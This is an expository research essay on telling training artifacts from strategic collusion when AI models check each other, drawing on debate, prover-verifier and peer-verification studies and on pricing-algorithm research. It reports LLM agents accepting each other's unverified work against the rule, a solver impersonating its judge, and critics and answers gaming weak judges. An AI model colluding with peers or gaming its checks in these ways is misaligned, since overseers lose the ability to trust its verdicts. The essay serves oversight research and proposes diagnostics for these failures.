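# Telling training artifacts from strategic collusion when AI models oversee each other

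## One failure with several possible causes

An oversight game is a training or deployment setup in which AI models check or contest each other's outputs. Researchers build these games because a capable model's argument may be too long, or its flaw too subtle, for people to judge directly. A second model can look for the flaw so that the human only has to follow a dispute or read a verdict, but this depends on the second model really looking. Pairs of models sometimes settle into a degenerate equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which both still score well but the check no longer gives information about whether the work is correct. This can look like a conspiracy, and sometimes it may be one. In other cases, the training process or plain feedback leads both models to the same pattern without either working out what the other will do. It is useful to know which cause is at work because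 a fix for one can fail for another.

### Debate, prover-verifier games and peer verification

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest between two models before a human judge. Each model answers the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge can choose between the answers without comparing everything about the two places.

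Debate is a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so each model tries to win at the other's expense. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If the claim holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Later setups often fix the sides in advance. The debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each model a statement, forbids conceding and makes winning the primary objective.

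Debaters have little to gain from a pact, since they cannot both win more often. Remembering earlier debates should not help them either, because Irving and colleagues argue that optimal play in a zero-sum game treats each round as separate. The judge is a more plausible cause of empty debates. If confident accusation wins rounds, both debaters learn to use it, and verdicts become less accurate even though one debater still wins each time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains models with an AI judge, describes a debater that spent its rebuttal on bold type, capitals and accusations against its opponent. The extra turn still helped, since with it a weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as a standard judge did with one turn fewer.

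Some debates give the judge little information because the critic lacks skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that in code and logic tasks, a critic improved the reward labels only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. When a critic can't do this, its lack of skill is enough to explain an uninformative debate, without assuming collusion.

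In a prover-verifier game, the prover gives an answer and an argument for it, and the verifier, usually a weaker model, accepts or rejects the answer. Training typically rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for having its answers accepted. In the degenerate case, the verifier ignores the argument. If nine in ten answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right nine times in ten, and the prover is rewarded whatever it writes. The verifier could do better only if the arguments helped it tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the prover has no reason to write such arguments. Game theorists call this pattern a babbling equilibrium.

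Some designs are meant to make such a failure visible in the score. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a variant of the game in which a prover splits its argument into subclaims and an estimator judges how likely each one is. The analysis assumes that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. Under that assumption, the prover answers correctly with high probability if the conclusion does not depend on a small set of evidence and the prover claims only what it can know. If no argument meets these conditions, the prover's expected payoff falls below a known threshold, so an experimenter could detect the failure from the payoff.

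In peer verification, two agents each do a task and then review the other's work. In the version that most of the recent evidence on large language models (LLMs) comes from, the agents score highest when they raise no warnings, even if their reviews no longer check anything.

### The peer-verification game

Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced this version in September 2026, and two later papers reuse it and restate its results. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to resist the failure, and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines why it persists.

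Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode both get a task of the same kind, such as deciding whether a program has a bug, extracting records or searching a database. They solve it with software tools, and the environment keeps a raw log of every tool call. Then they exchange messages for five rounds, at most 200 characters a message, and each submits ACCEPT or REJECT on the other's work. The verdict must rest on the peer's complete raw log, with nothing omitted, compressed or summarised. Logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, while five messages carry about 1,000. So the log never arrives, and REJECT is the only verdict the rule permits, however good the work. (Cahyono's variant has two message rounds and mostly code tasks; the log does not fit there either.)

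The reward follows a different standard. Let $a_t$ be 1 if Alice's verdict in episode $t$ fits the facts about Bob's work (ACCEPT for a correct answer, REJECT for a wrong one) and 0 if it does not, and let $b_t$ be the same for Bob's verdict on Alice's work. Both agents receive

$$R_t = 10\,(a_t + b_t),$$

that is, ten points for each verdict that matches the truth, whether or not any evidence stood behind it. If the peer's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting blind earns an expected $10p$ from that verdict and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. Acceptance pays better whenever $p$ is above one half. The base model that Luo and colleagues ran, Qwen3.6-27B, gets about 87% of its tasks right, which makes it 8.7 points against 1.3. A pair that follows the rule can expect 2.6 points an episode, and a pair that waives it 17.4.

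After the verdicts, an agent that rejected correct work reads that its verdict was wrong. It then writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory. The system prompt asks the agent to maximise total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the written instructions give the policy priority. The feedback pushes the agent away from the policy, and does so more often the better its peer is at its job.

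An episode is collusive if both agents accept even though neither has the complete log. The collusion rate is the share of such episodes. A trajectory is a full run of ten episodes, and it counts as collusive if at least one of them is. Collusion has converged if a mutual acceptance occurs by episode 6 and at most one later episode breaks the pattern. In one run that Luo and colleagues print, the agents do not accept each other in the first three episodes but do in the remaining seven. The collusion rate is therefore 70%, and the trajectory is both collusive and converged.

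According to Luo and colleagues, the original study's headline finding was that agents across ten models came to accept each other without the log in 93.6% of trajectories (Cahyono rounds this to 94%). A trajectory counts toward this figure if mutual acceptance occurs in just one of its ten episodes. The rate per episode is lower, ranging from 14% to 85% depending on the model, on the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored.

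The collusion rate also records an outcome without identifying its cause, so it doesn't show whether the two agents coordinated. Two agents that each abandoned the rule independently get the same score as two that agreed to abandon it. Both cases occur, and Cahyono, following the original study, separates pairs that first accept after an explicit agreement in the chat from pairs in which one agent privately relaxes the rule.

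### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists ran into the same ambiguity with pricing algorithms. In simulations where two sellers let learning algorithms set their prices, prices end up above the competitive level even though nobody tells the algorithms to cooperate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, follow the economist Joseph Harrington in defining collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. They call the collusion genuine when each algorithm keeps its price high to avoid retaliation by its rival, and spurious when the price stays high only because the algorithm is missing a chance to earn more.

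A price chart cannot distinguish the two, so Calvano and colleagues intervene. They remove the sellers' memory of past prices or their concern for future profit, both of which retaliation requires, or they force one seller to cut its price and record how the other responds. If prices stay high without memory or concern for future profit, the threat of retaliation cannot be sustaining them. There are several explanations for such prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace them to biases in the two learners' estimates that reinforce each other, and *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that algorithms with no information about the strategic interaction can converge on outcomes that look collusive.

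The labels are less settled than they sound. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) counts at least three different phenomena under the name "algorithmic collusion". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, re-examined the learning setup behind the "genuine" verdict. They reproduced the apparent retaliation and found that it deters a simple one-period price cut but not the most profitable plan of deviation. They describe the deterrence as genuine with respect to the first and spurious with respect to the second. That seems right, and it means that a label should always be reported together with the intervention it is based on.

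### Two causes, defined by what would change them

The same approach works for oversight games, where each cause predicts what happens when an experimenter changes something. Intention would be a poor criterion because a table of learned prices has no intention that anyone could inspect, and an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

An optimization artifact is a degenerate equilibrium produced by the learning algorithm, the shared weights or a flaw in the reward, without either agent representing the other's policy. If a pattern is an artifact, a different learning algorithm in the same game should remove it, unless the cause is a flaw in the reward. Hiding information about the other agent should not change the pattern. If one agent is forced to deviate, the other should not tailor its response to the deviation, and the deviating agent may well earn more.

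Strategic collusion is a degenerate equilibrium that holds because each agent represents how the other will act or respond, and conditions its own behaviour on that. It should behave in nearly the opposite way to a training artifact. The pattern should survive a change of learning algorithm, as long as the new one learns competently, and it should collapse when the partner can no longer reciprocate or when reciprocating no longer brings a benefit. If one agent is forced to deviate, the other should respond in a way that makes deviating not worthwhile.

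### Adaptation within a single interaction

The peer-verification game fits neither description well. The models' weights stay fixed during play, so no learning algorithm could have drifted during the game, yet the behaviour changes. Luo and colleagues report that mutual acceptance never appears in the first episode, and that in their base model it first appears between the second and the sixth. Cahyono also ran 45 pairs for ten episodes each with no reward and no verdict review, and none colluded.

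This is in-context adaptation, in which feedback in the agent's memory changes its behaviour within one interaction while its weights stay fixed. It need not involve strategy. Under the reward formula, Alice's switch from REJECT to ACCEPT adds an expected 7.4 points (at $p = 0.87$) whatever Bob's verdict is, so she has to learn that Bob's work is usually right but does not have to predict what he will do in return.

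Strategy is possible in this game because half of Alice's reward depends on Bob's verdict about her. An agent could accept in the hope that its partner will do the same, and the pairs that reach an explicit agreement may be doing this. The 93.6% figure doesn't separate strategic acceptances from training artifacts.

### Which remedy reaches which cause

An operator who finds a check that no longer catches problems can fix the optimizer, change the incentive, reset the agents' memory or pair the agents with different partners. The definitions imply roughly the following.

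| Remedy | Optimization artifact | Strategic collusion | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different learning algorithm, same game | Ends it, unless the reward is the flaw | Little effect if the new learner is competent | No effect during play |
| No more gain from colluding | Little effect, unless the reward was the flaw and training resumes | Ends it | May fail while the agent remembers past rewards |
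| Memory reset | No effect on habits in the weights | Ends it until the agents rebuild their expectations | Ends it until feedback rebuilds it |
| New partner | Depends on whether the habit sits in one policy or in the fit between two | Ends it, or starts a new negotiation | Leaves it in the agent that remembers |

Evidence supports the optimizer fix for pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless sellers priced competitively once they explored at random instead of starting from inflated value estimates. An operator of two LLM agents with fixed weights can't make this kind of change.

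Cahyono tried the other remedies on pairs that had already begun to collude, using three models from different families. After reading that rewards had stopped, the agents still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of the following episodes, which is hard to explain if they were colluding only to earn more points. When one colluder was replaced with a newcomer that followed the rule, the remaining colluder kept waiving it. Wiping both agents' memories after the rewards had stopped reduced collusion to zero in all three models. Adaptation would explain that result, but so would strategic collusion, since an agent without memory has also lost what it knew about its partner. When the rewards continued, collusion returned after the wipe, in 12%, 79% and 16% of the next five episodes.

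Making the rule possible to follow worked immediately. After Cahyono lifted the message limit so that messages could include complete logs, agents with a history of collusion accepted deliberately faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

Retraining can also work, even though the habit formed without any change to the weights. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward for verdicts based on the log, and its collusion rate on held-out task sequences fell from 65.0% to 1.0% under the same misleading feedback. The model's readiness to bend a rule after such feedback was evidently a property of its weights. Training on the game's own reward would instead reinforce unsupported acceptance, as they point out. An operator who did that could turn an adaptation that a memory reset removes into an optimization artifact that remains after the reset.

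## How training without strategy can empty a check of its content

Researchers have seen optimization artifacts, or failures close to them, in image generators, text classifiers and language models. The causes differ, and each should produce evidence that an experimenter can measure before asking whether the models acted strategically.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into fake images, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Two failures soon became familiar. In mode collapse, the generator makes only the few kinds of image that the discriminator currently accepts as real. In cycling, the discriminator learns to reject one kind, the generator switches to another, and the discriminator loses its ability to detect the first.

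Cycling needs very little machinery. Let one player choose a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small while the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t,$$

then $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step. The players spiral away from the equilibrium, and neither holds any picture of the other. The trace to look for is lost ground against old opponents: the current discriminator fails on fakes that an earlier version caught, even if its score against the current generator looks steady.

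A check can also become uninformative because training succeeded. If a generator learns to match the real images perfectly, the best discriminator gives every image a one-half probability of being real, so its verdicts carry no information. Likewise, in an oversight game, a verifier that accepts everything may be facing a prover that is always right. A measurement from outside the game, such as an answer key, is needed to distinguish success from collapse.

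### The order of moves in prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines which versions of the prover-verifier game have good equilibria. In the game, the verifier wants to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover wants it to answer "yes" whatever the truth is. A good protocol is complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

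A game with two possible messages is enough to show the difficulty. The answer is yes or no with equal probability, and only the prover knows it. The prover can send a proof, which exists only if the answer is yes, or a blank, which it can always send. The verifier sees only the message. In the good equilibrium, the prover sends the proof whenever it has one, and the verifier answers yes to a proof and no to a blank.

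In the babbling equilibrium, the prover always sends a blank, and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of one half whatever it receives. The verifier can't improve on this alone, since a blank carries no information. The prover can't improve either, since the verifier would treat a proof exactly like a blank. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can start the good protocol by itself.

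Which of these outcomes is stable depends on who commits first. A verifier that commits first can commit to accepting only proofs, and the prover's best reply is to send them. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, as long as the verifier commits before seeing the particular question. (If it sees the question first, it can commit to the right answer and needs no prover.) A prover that commits first does better by always sending blanks, which limits its loss to one bit per question. If it sent honest proofs, the verifier would learn that a blank means no, and the logarithmic loss makes the prover's penalty for a confident "no" infinite.

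The existence of a good equilibrium is therefore not enough, because training also has to reach it. For a slightly larger version of the example, Anil and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent by both players reaches the good protocol as long as the prover initially sends every permitted message with some probability. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that a penalty keeps the verifier's answers short of certainty. If the prover's gradient instead includes the verifier's best reply, training ends with the prover sending only blanks. The check fails because the training formula takes the verifier's reply into account in advance. The finished prover sends a blank whatever it sees and doesn't need to predict anyone.

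In practice, the risk that the verifier will ignore the prover's messages seems to arise early in training. Anil and colleagues found that updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped prevent this, and they recommend training the prover on the task beforehand so that its first messages carry some information. Both measures adjust the optimizer, which is the kind of change that should remove an optimization artifact.

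An experimenter can detect this failure by shuffling the prover's messages between questions. If the verifier ignores the messages, its accuracy will stay the same and will match its accuracy with no prover. Shuffling will not detect a verifier that has learned to use the prover's "tell", which Anil and colleagues warn may happen. A tell is an irrelevant feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. A verifier that relies on it can be highly accurate during training without checking any proofs.

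To catch this, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the messages directly to get them accepted. They compared a verifier trained against the usual prover with one trained with a cooperative prover that always argued for the true answer. In both the message task and a visual task, where the prover tells the verifier where in an image to look, both verifiers still accepted the true cases. The cooperatively trained verifier also accepted every false case, while the other rejected all or nearly all of them. (The tables report the cooperatively trained verifier's result as zero precision, which can't be right alongside perfect recall. The captions also call the measure specificity, the share of false cases rejected, and that fits.) The visual-task results are the best of four training runs, so they show what the game can produce but not how reliably.

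### A code found by gradient descent

Cooperative rationalization is closer to what people imagine as collusion. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and another, the predictor, guesses the text's label from those words alone. The selected words should be the reason for the label, so that a person can check the label. But training rewards both networks only for accurate guesses and short selections.

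*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of this failure. The selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor gets every label right from the word's position, and the words themselves explain nothing. Something similar happened with beer reviews, in a model whose selector also received a predicted label and so only needed some way to pass it on. From a review that complained of sediment and a "washed out yellow color", the selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no".

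It is tempting to describe this as a secret agreement, and Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, do write that the selector may "collude" with the predictor. Their own account of the origin needs no agreement. Suppose that every review contains a full stop, that half the reviews are positive, and that random starting weights lead the selector to pick the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. When the predictor sees a full stop, the review is positive 60% of the time, so it learns to lean that way. This makes it pay for the selector to pick full stops in positive reviews more often, and the 60% climbs. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a pattern $T$ can be independent of the label $Y$ in the data, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$, and still become informative once a particular selector $g$ decides when to show it:

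$$P(Y \mid T, g) \neq P(Y).$$

To test how readily a predictor finds such signals, the researchers trained a selector without involving the label. It learned only to pick about 10% of each beer review, in effect at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached roughly 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little that an ordinary reader of reviews could use. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, as it would have with a working code like the one using first and last words, so much of it was memorisation.

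Two measurements should reveal such a code. The first trains a new predictor on the words the selector left out. If the selector has picked punctuation instead of reasons, the reasons are still among those words, and the new predictor should do well. It can also do well when the selector has picked real reasons, because a long review may give its verdict several times. Yu and colleagues build this test into training by adding the new predictor as a third player and rewarding the selector when it fails. The second measurement gives the selected words to a predictor trained on full texts. If it does much worse than the selector's original partner, the partner relies on something other than the words' meaning.

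Both measurements would give the same results if the networks had planned the code. But the design makes planning an unnecessary explanation, because the selector sees only the text, the predictor sees only the selection, and neither remembers earlier rounds in which it could have studied the other. Language models are much more capable of such planning, so in their case the design is weaker evidence against it.

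### Self-play on tasks that a model sets itself

In self-play, a model trains against itself or the partner it has trained with. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a form in which one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a Python program and an input, and as solver, it predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. The setup isolates a feature of many oversight games, a reward based on agreement between models, though it is not strictly an oversight game because neither role reviews the other's work.

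The experiment varies the rewards and a gate that decides which tasks enter training. When the gate is on, a task enters only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward can be "grounded", comparing its answer with the real output, or it can be based on agreement, in which case the solver answers each task 16 times and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's failures, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

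Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations and repeated them in a tiny artificial language whose programs always output a single integer. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Proposer measured against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
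| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, even the agreement reward was safe. With it off, every Python run collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the easiest way to score is to give the same answer every time. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group, so once all 16 answers match, the rewards no longer differ and the model stops learning. Under the grounded reward, the runs collapsed because some programs had unstable output, for example from random ordering, which made the "correct" answer meaningless. The artificial language can't produce such programs, and there the grounded runs stayed near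 their starting accuracy while the agreement runs still fell. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward was sufficient without the gate. That is true for learning, but the runs in the artificial language show that a grounded reward can at least prevent a collapse when the tasks are unambiguous.

The sign of this failure is a gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy. In the two ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, this gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver was earning near-perfect reward with almost no correct answers. The gap is also an early warning. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the tasks that the gate should have blocked, the gap on training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test tasks barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. When they let through 40%, that test accuracy was 0.004, but an average over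 several kinds of test still looked normal.

One result resembles collusion more than the others. With the gate off and the agreement reward in place, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer was measured against the real output than when it was measured against its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer measured against real output writes clean, well-structured tasks on which consensus is easy. Elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The cause of the faster collapse is still a guess, but neither explanation involves one role predicting the other.

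### A judge that accepts more and more wrong answers

Rewarding agreement has an obvious weakness, and a judge that decides whether an answer is right can fail in much the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Zhou kept a separate key that neither the training nor the judge used.

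Over two rounds of this, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938. The share that was actually correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. These are averages over three runs on 1,319 test problems, for a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters that had to answer without extended reasoning. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $c$ the share of correct answers, $f$ the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and $m$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Then

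$$p - c = (1 - c)\,f - c\,m \;\le\; 1 - c.$$

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and training raised it to 0.735, close to the maximum of about 0.79. If a model is usually right, the gap has to be small. When Zhou allowed chain-of-thought reasoning, which put starting accuracy at 0.836 on a related problem set, the gap was only 0.086.

The control is the most useful part for separating the possible causes. Zhou kept the data and the training algorithm the same but based the reward on exact matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. The judge's inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points, so the effect comes from optimising this particular reward, not from the algorithm alone. A second experiment, which involved no training, supports this. Zhou sampled 16 programs per coding problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. The gap between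 the judge's approval and the programs' real test results grew from 0.20 with one sample to 0.588 with 16. Two very different ways of optimising led to the same failure, as one would expect when the flaw is in the reward.

A full stop means "positive" only to the partner that learned the punctuation code, but judges from other model families also accepted Zhou's wrong answers more often after training. The rate rose from 0.480 to 0.568 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.764 to 0.918 for Gemma-3-12B. If a new judge gave the same verdicts here, it would mean that the judges share a blind spot, though an experimenter might take the agreement as a sign that the check was sound.

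Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's did help. Its acceptance rate on wrong answers fell to 0.012, compared with 0.719 under a prompt that told it to recompute the answer but didn't make it commit to one first. The judge could solve the problems, but seeing a plausible answer was enough to stop it from doing so.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation. Artifacts are therefore likely to vary between random seeds, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a setup is safe.

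### A critic that won by length

In Zhou's setup, no opponent pointed out mistakes to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, includes one. In its main version, Alice writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is $1 - r$, so the rewards are constant-sum apart from penalties for length and formatting. One model, roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles under different prompts, and training in either role updates the same weights. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed during training.

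The team measured the health of the check separately from the reward, by correlating the judge's verdicts with an answer key. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let $p$ again be the pass rate and $c$ the share of correct answers, and let $h$ be the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted. The coefficient is then

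$$\frac{h - pc}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,c(1-c)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. This suits the problem because a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, even if most answers are right.

Without Bob, Alice's reward again rose while her accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included commentary in which she impersonated the judge or an opponent. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak of 0.747, compared with a peak of 0.726 without Bob and 0.773 for a model trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, and the team notes that its statistics overstate the certainty because several attempts at the same question are not independent. The more important result is that the judge's correlation with the truth held steady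 for much longer with Bob, which allowed training to continue.

This depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats this as the probable outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. A limit of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but made the critiques too short to explain a subtle error.

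When Bob, the critic, wins by writing longer critiques, the check no longer tests whether Alice's solution is correct. Alice loses when this happens, so it is hard to read as collusion between the two. The total reward is fixed, so it can't reveal the problem. The signs are a lopsided win rate together with growing critiques and a judge that rejects correct answers. Changing Bob's instructions did not change his general drift. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice, but training produced the same nitpicking critic from both. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

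Shared weights may also leave Bob unable to see an error that the same network made as Alice. But when the team trained Bob separately with true labels, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the true verdict, he improved only slowly, so the main difficulty in this setting was apparently convincing the judge of the truth. The team also looked for the cycling known from adversarial networks by matching each role against slightly older and newer versions of the other, and saw no clear sign of it.

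*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a concurrent experiment with a similar design but a different result. The solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used an easier problem set, which its model could already mostly solve, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team stresses these differences, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered. It does show that a debate can train a better solver while its judge gets worse, so an experimenter who tracked only the solver's accuracy would conclude that the oversight was working.

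## Changing the learning algorithm while keeping the game

An experimenter can test whether the learning process caused a degenerate equilibrium by training the same agents again with a different algorithm, keeping the payoffs and each agent's information the same. If the outcome changes, the algorithm was part of its cause. If the outcome doesn't change, the cause must be something the two runs share, which could be strategy but could also be a flawed reward, as with Zhou's judge.

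Most of the evidence on this test comes from simulated pricing games, where the learners are simple enough for researchers to prove which strategies they converge to. Fewer experiments use language models, and those study self-play and social dilemmas, not oversight games.

### Two sellers that overcharge by accident

Two sellers, Alice and Bob, can each charge 0.5 or 2 for the same product, which costs nothing to make. Buyers purchase 3 units minus the lower price, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices match. Alice's profit is then:

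| | Bob charges 2 | Bob charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice earns more by charging the low price, whatever Bob does, but both sellers would earn more if both charged the high price than if both charged the low one.

Each seller leaves the choice to a program that has no access to this table or to the other seller's price. The program keeps an estimate $Q_a$ of the profit from each price $a$ and charges the price with the higher estimate. It then moves that estimate part of the way towards the profit $r$ it received:

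$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\,(r - Q_a).$$

The estimate for the other price does not change. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and both programs start with an estimate of 1 for the high price and 1.2 for the low one. In the first round both charge the low price of 0.5 and earn 0.625, so the low-price estimate falls to 1.085. In the second round it falls to 0.993. This is below the high-price estimate for both programs, so they switch to the high price in the same round. Both then earn 1, which equals their estimate, so nothing changes after that.

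Either seller could now earn 1.25 by undercutting. But each program tried the low price only when the other was trying it too, so its estimate for the low price is less than undercutting would earn. If the high-price estimate had started below 0.625, the low-price estimate could never have fallen below it, and the sellers would have stayed at the competitive price.

The starting values here are only illustrative, but the game comes from Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. In the mechanism they call spontaneous coupling, two independent learners develop correlated estimates because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

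Coupling can also survive random experiments. In their main example, Alice and Bob each have two dollars and may put them into a pool that grows by a factor $g$ and is then split equally. With $g = 1.8$, each gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. The programs choose at random in 10% of rounds, and their estimates also count expected future payoffs. They end up cooperating most of the time, in a cycle:

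1. While both cooperate, an occasional random defection earns 3.8, and the estimate for defection slowly rises.
2. One program, say Alice's, begins to defect. Bob's program now earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so it soon defects too.
3. Joint defection pays 2. The estimate for defection drops quickly because both programs now update it in nearly every round.
4. The estimate for cooperation hardly moves, since the programs rarely try it. It still reflects the period when the other side cooperated, so both return to cooperation.

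The programs keep no record of past moves, so they cannot be punishing a defection. Their behavior still looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, because an observer would see a defection, a short price war and a return to peace.

More exploration breaks the cycle. For programs that start with equal estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cooperative outcome disappears once the share of random choices reaches

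$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}},$$

which is two thirds when $g = 1.8$. (One passage in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal result and the simulations agree.) Researchers usually set this share at 10% or less.

Updating both estimates after every round also works if the program can calculate what the other action would have earned. In the pricing example, two rounds at the low price would then leave the estimates at 0.993 for the low price and 0.64 for the high price, and the sellers would never switch. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same relative speed learns the dominant strategy whatever algorithm its opponents use, as long as they keep trying every action occasionally. But this change gives the learner extra information as well as a new update rule, so raising the exploration rate is the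 cleaner test.

### Learners that fall into step

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan study even simpler learners, called bandits, which estimate the value of each action as the plain average of its past payoffs. Two sellers again choose a high or a low price. Each gets $\beta$ if both choose high and $\gamma$ if both choose low. If only one chooses low, that seller gets 1 and the other gets 0, with $1 > \beta > \gamma > 0$.

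Let $\xi_H$ be the share of Alice's high-price rounds in which Bob also charged the high price, and $\xi_L$ the matching share for the low price. Her average from the high price is $\beta\xi_H$. Her average from the low price is $\gamma\xi_L + (1 - \xi_L)$. The high price therefore looks better to her program whenever

$$\beta\,\xi_H + (1-\gamma)\,\xi_L > 1.$$

Douglas and colleagues call these shares synchronicity. The price at which the sellers match matters as well as how often they match. In an example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the prices match in ten of twelve rounds and each seller undercuts the other once. If all ten matches are at the high price, the average payoff is about 0.45 for the high price and 1 for the low price. If five matches are at each price, the averages are about 0.42 and 0.375. Early competition can thus lead to later collusion, because it lowers the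 average payoff of the low price.

Two of their main results follow almost directly from the inequality. First, two copies of the same deterministic algorithm with the same history always choose the same price, so both shares equal 1, the left side is $\beta + 1 - \gamma$, and the high price always wins. Second, suppose both learners keep choosing at random and their probabilities settle down. If Bob charges the high price with probability $p$, then $\xi_H = p$ and $\xi_L = 1 - p$. The left side becomes a weighted average of $\beta$ and $1 - \gamma$, which are both below 1, so these learners never collude in the long run, whatever the payoffs.

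If two learners both explore at random for a single round and then commit, they collude with probability one quarter, and longer exploration makes collusion exponentially less likely. Small differences between deterministic learners prevent collusion less reliably. Douglas and colleagues gave two deterministic learners different bonuses for trying neglected actions, and 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games still ended in collusion. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 games ended in collusion.

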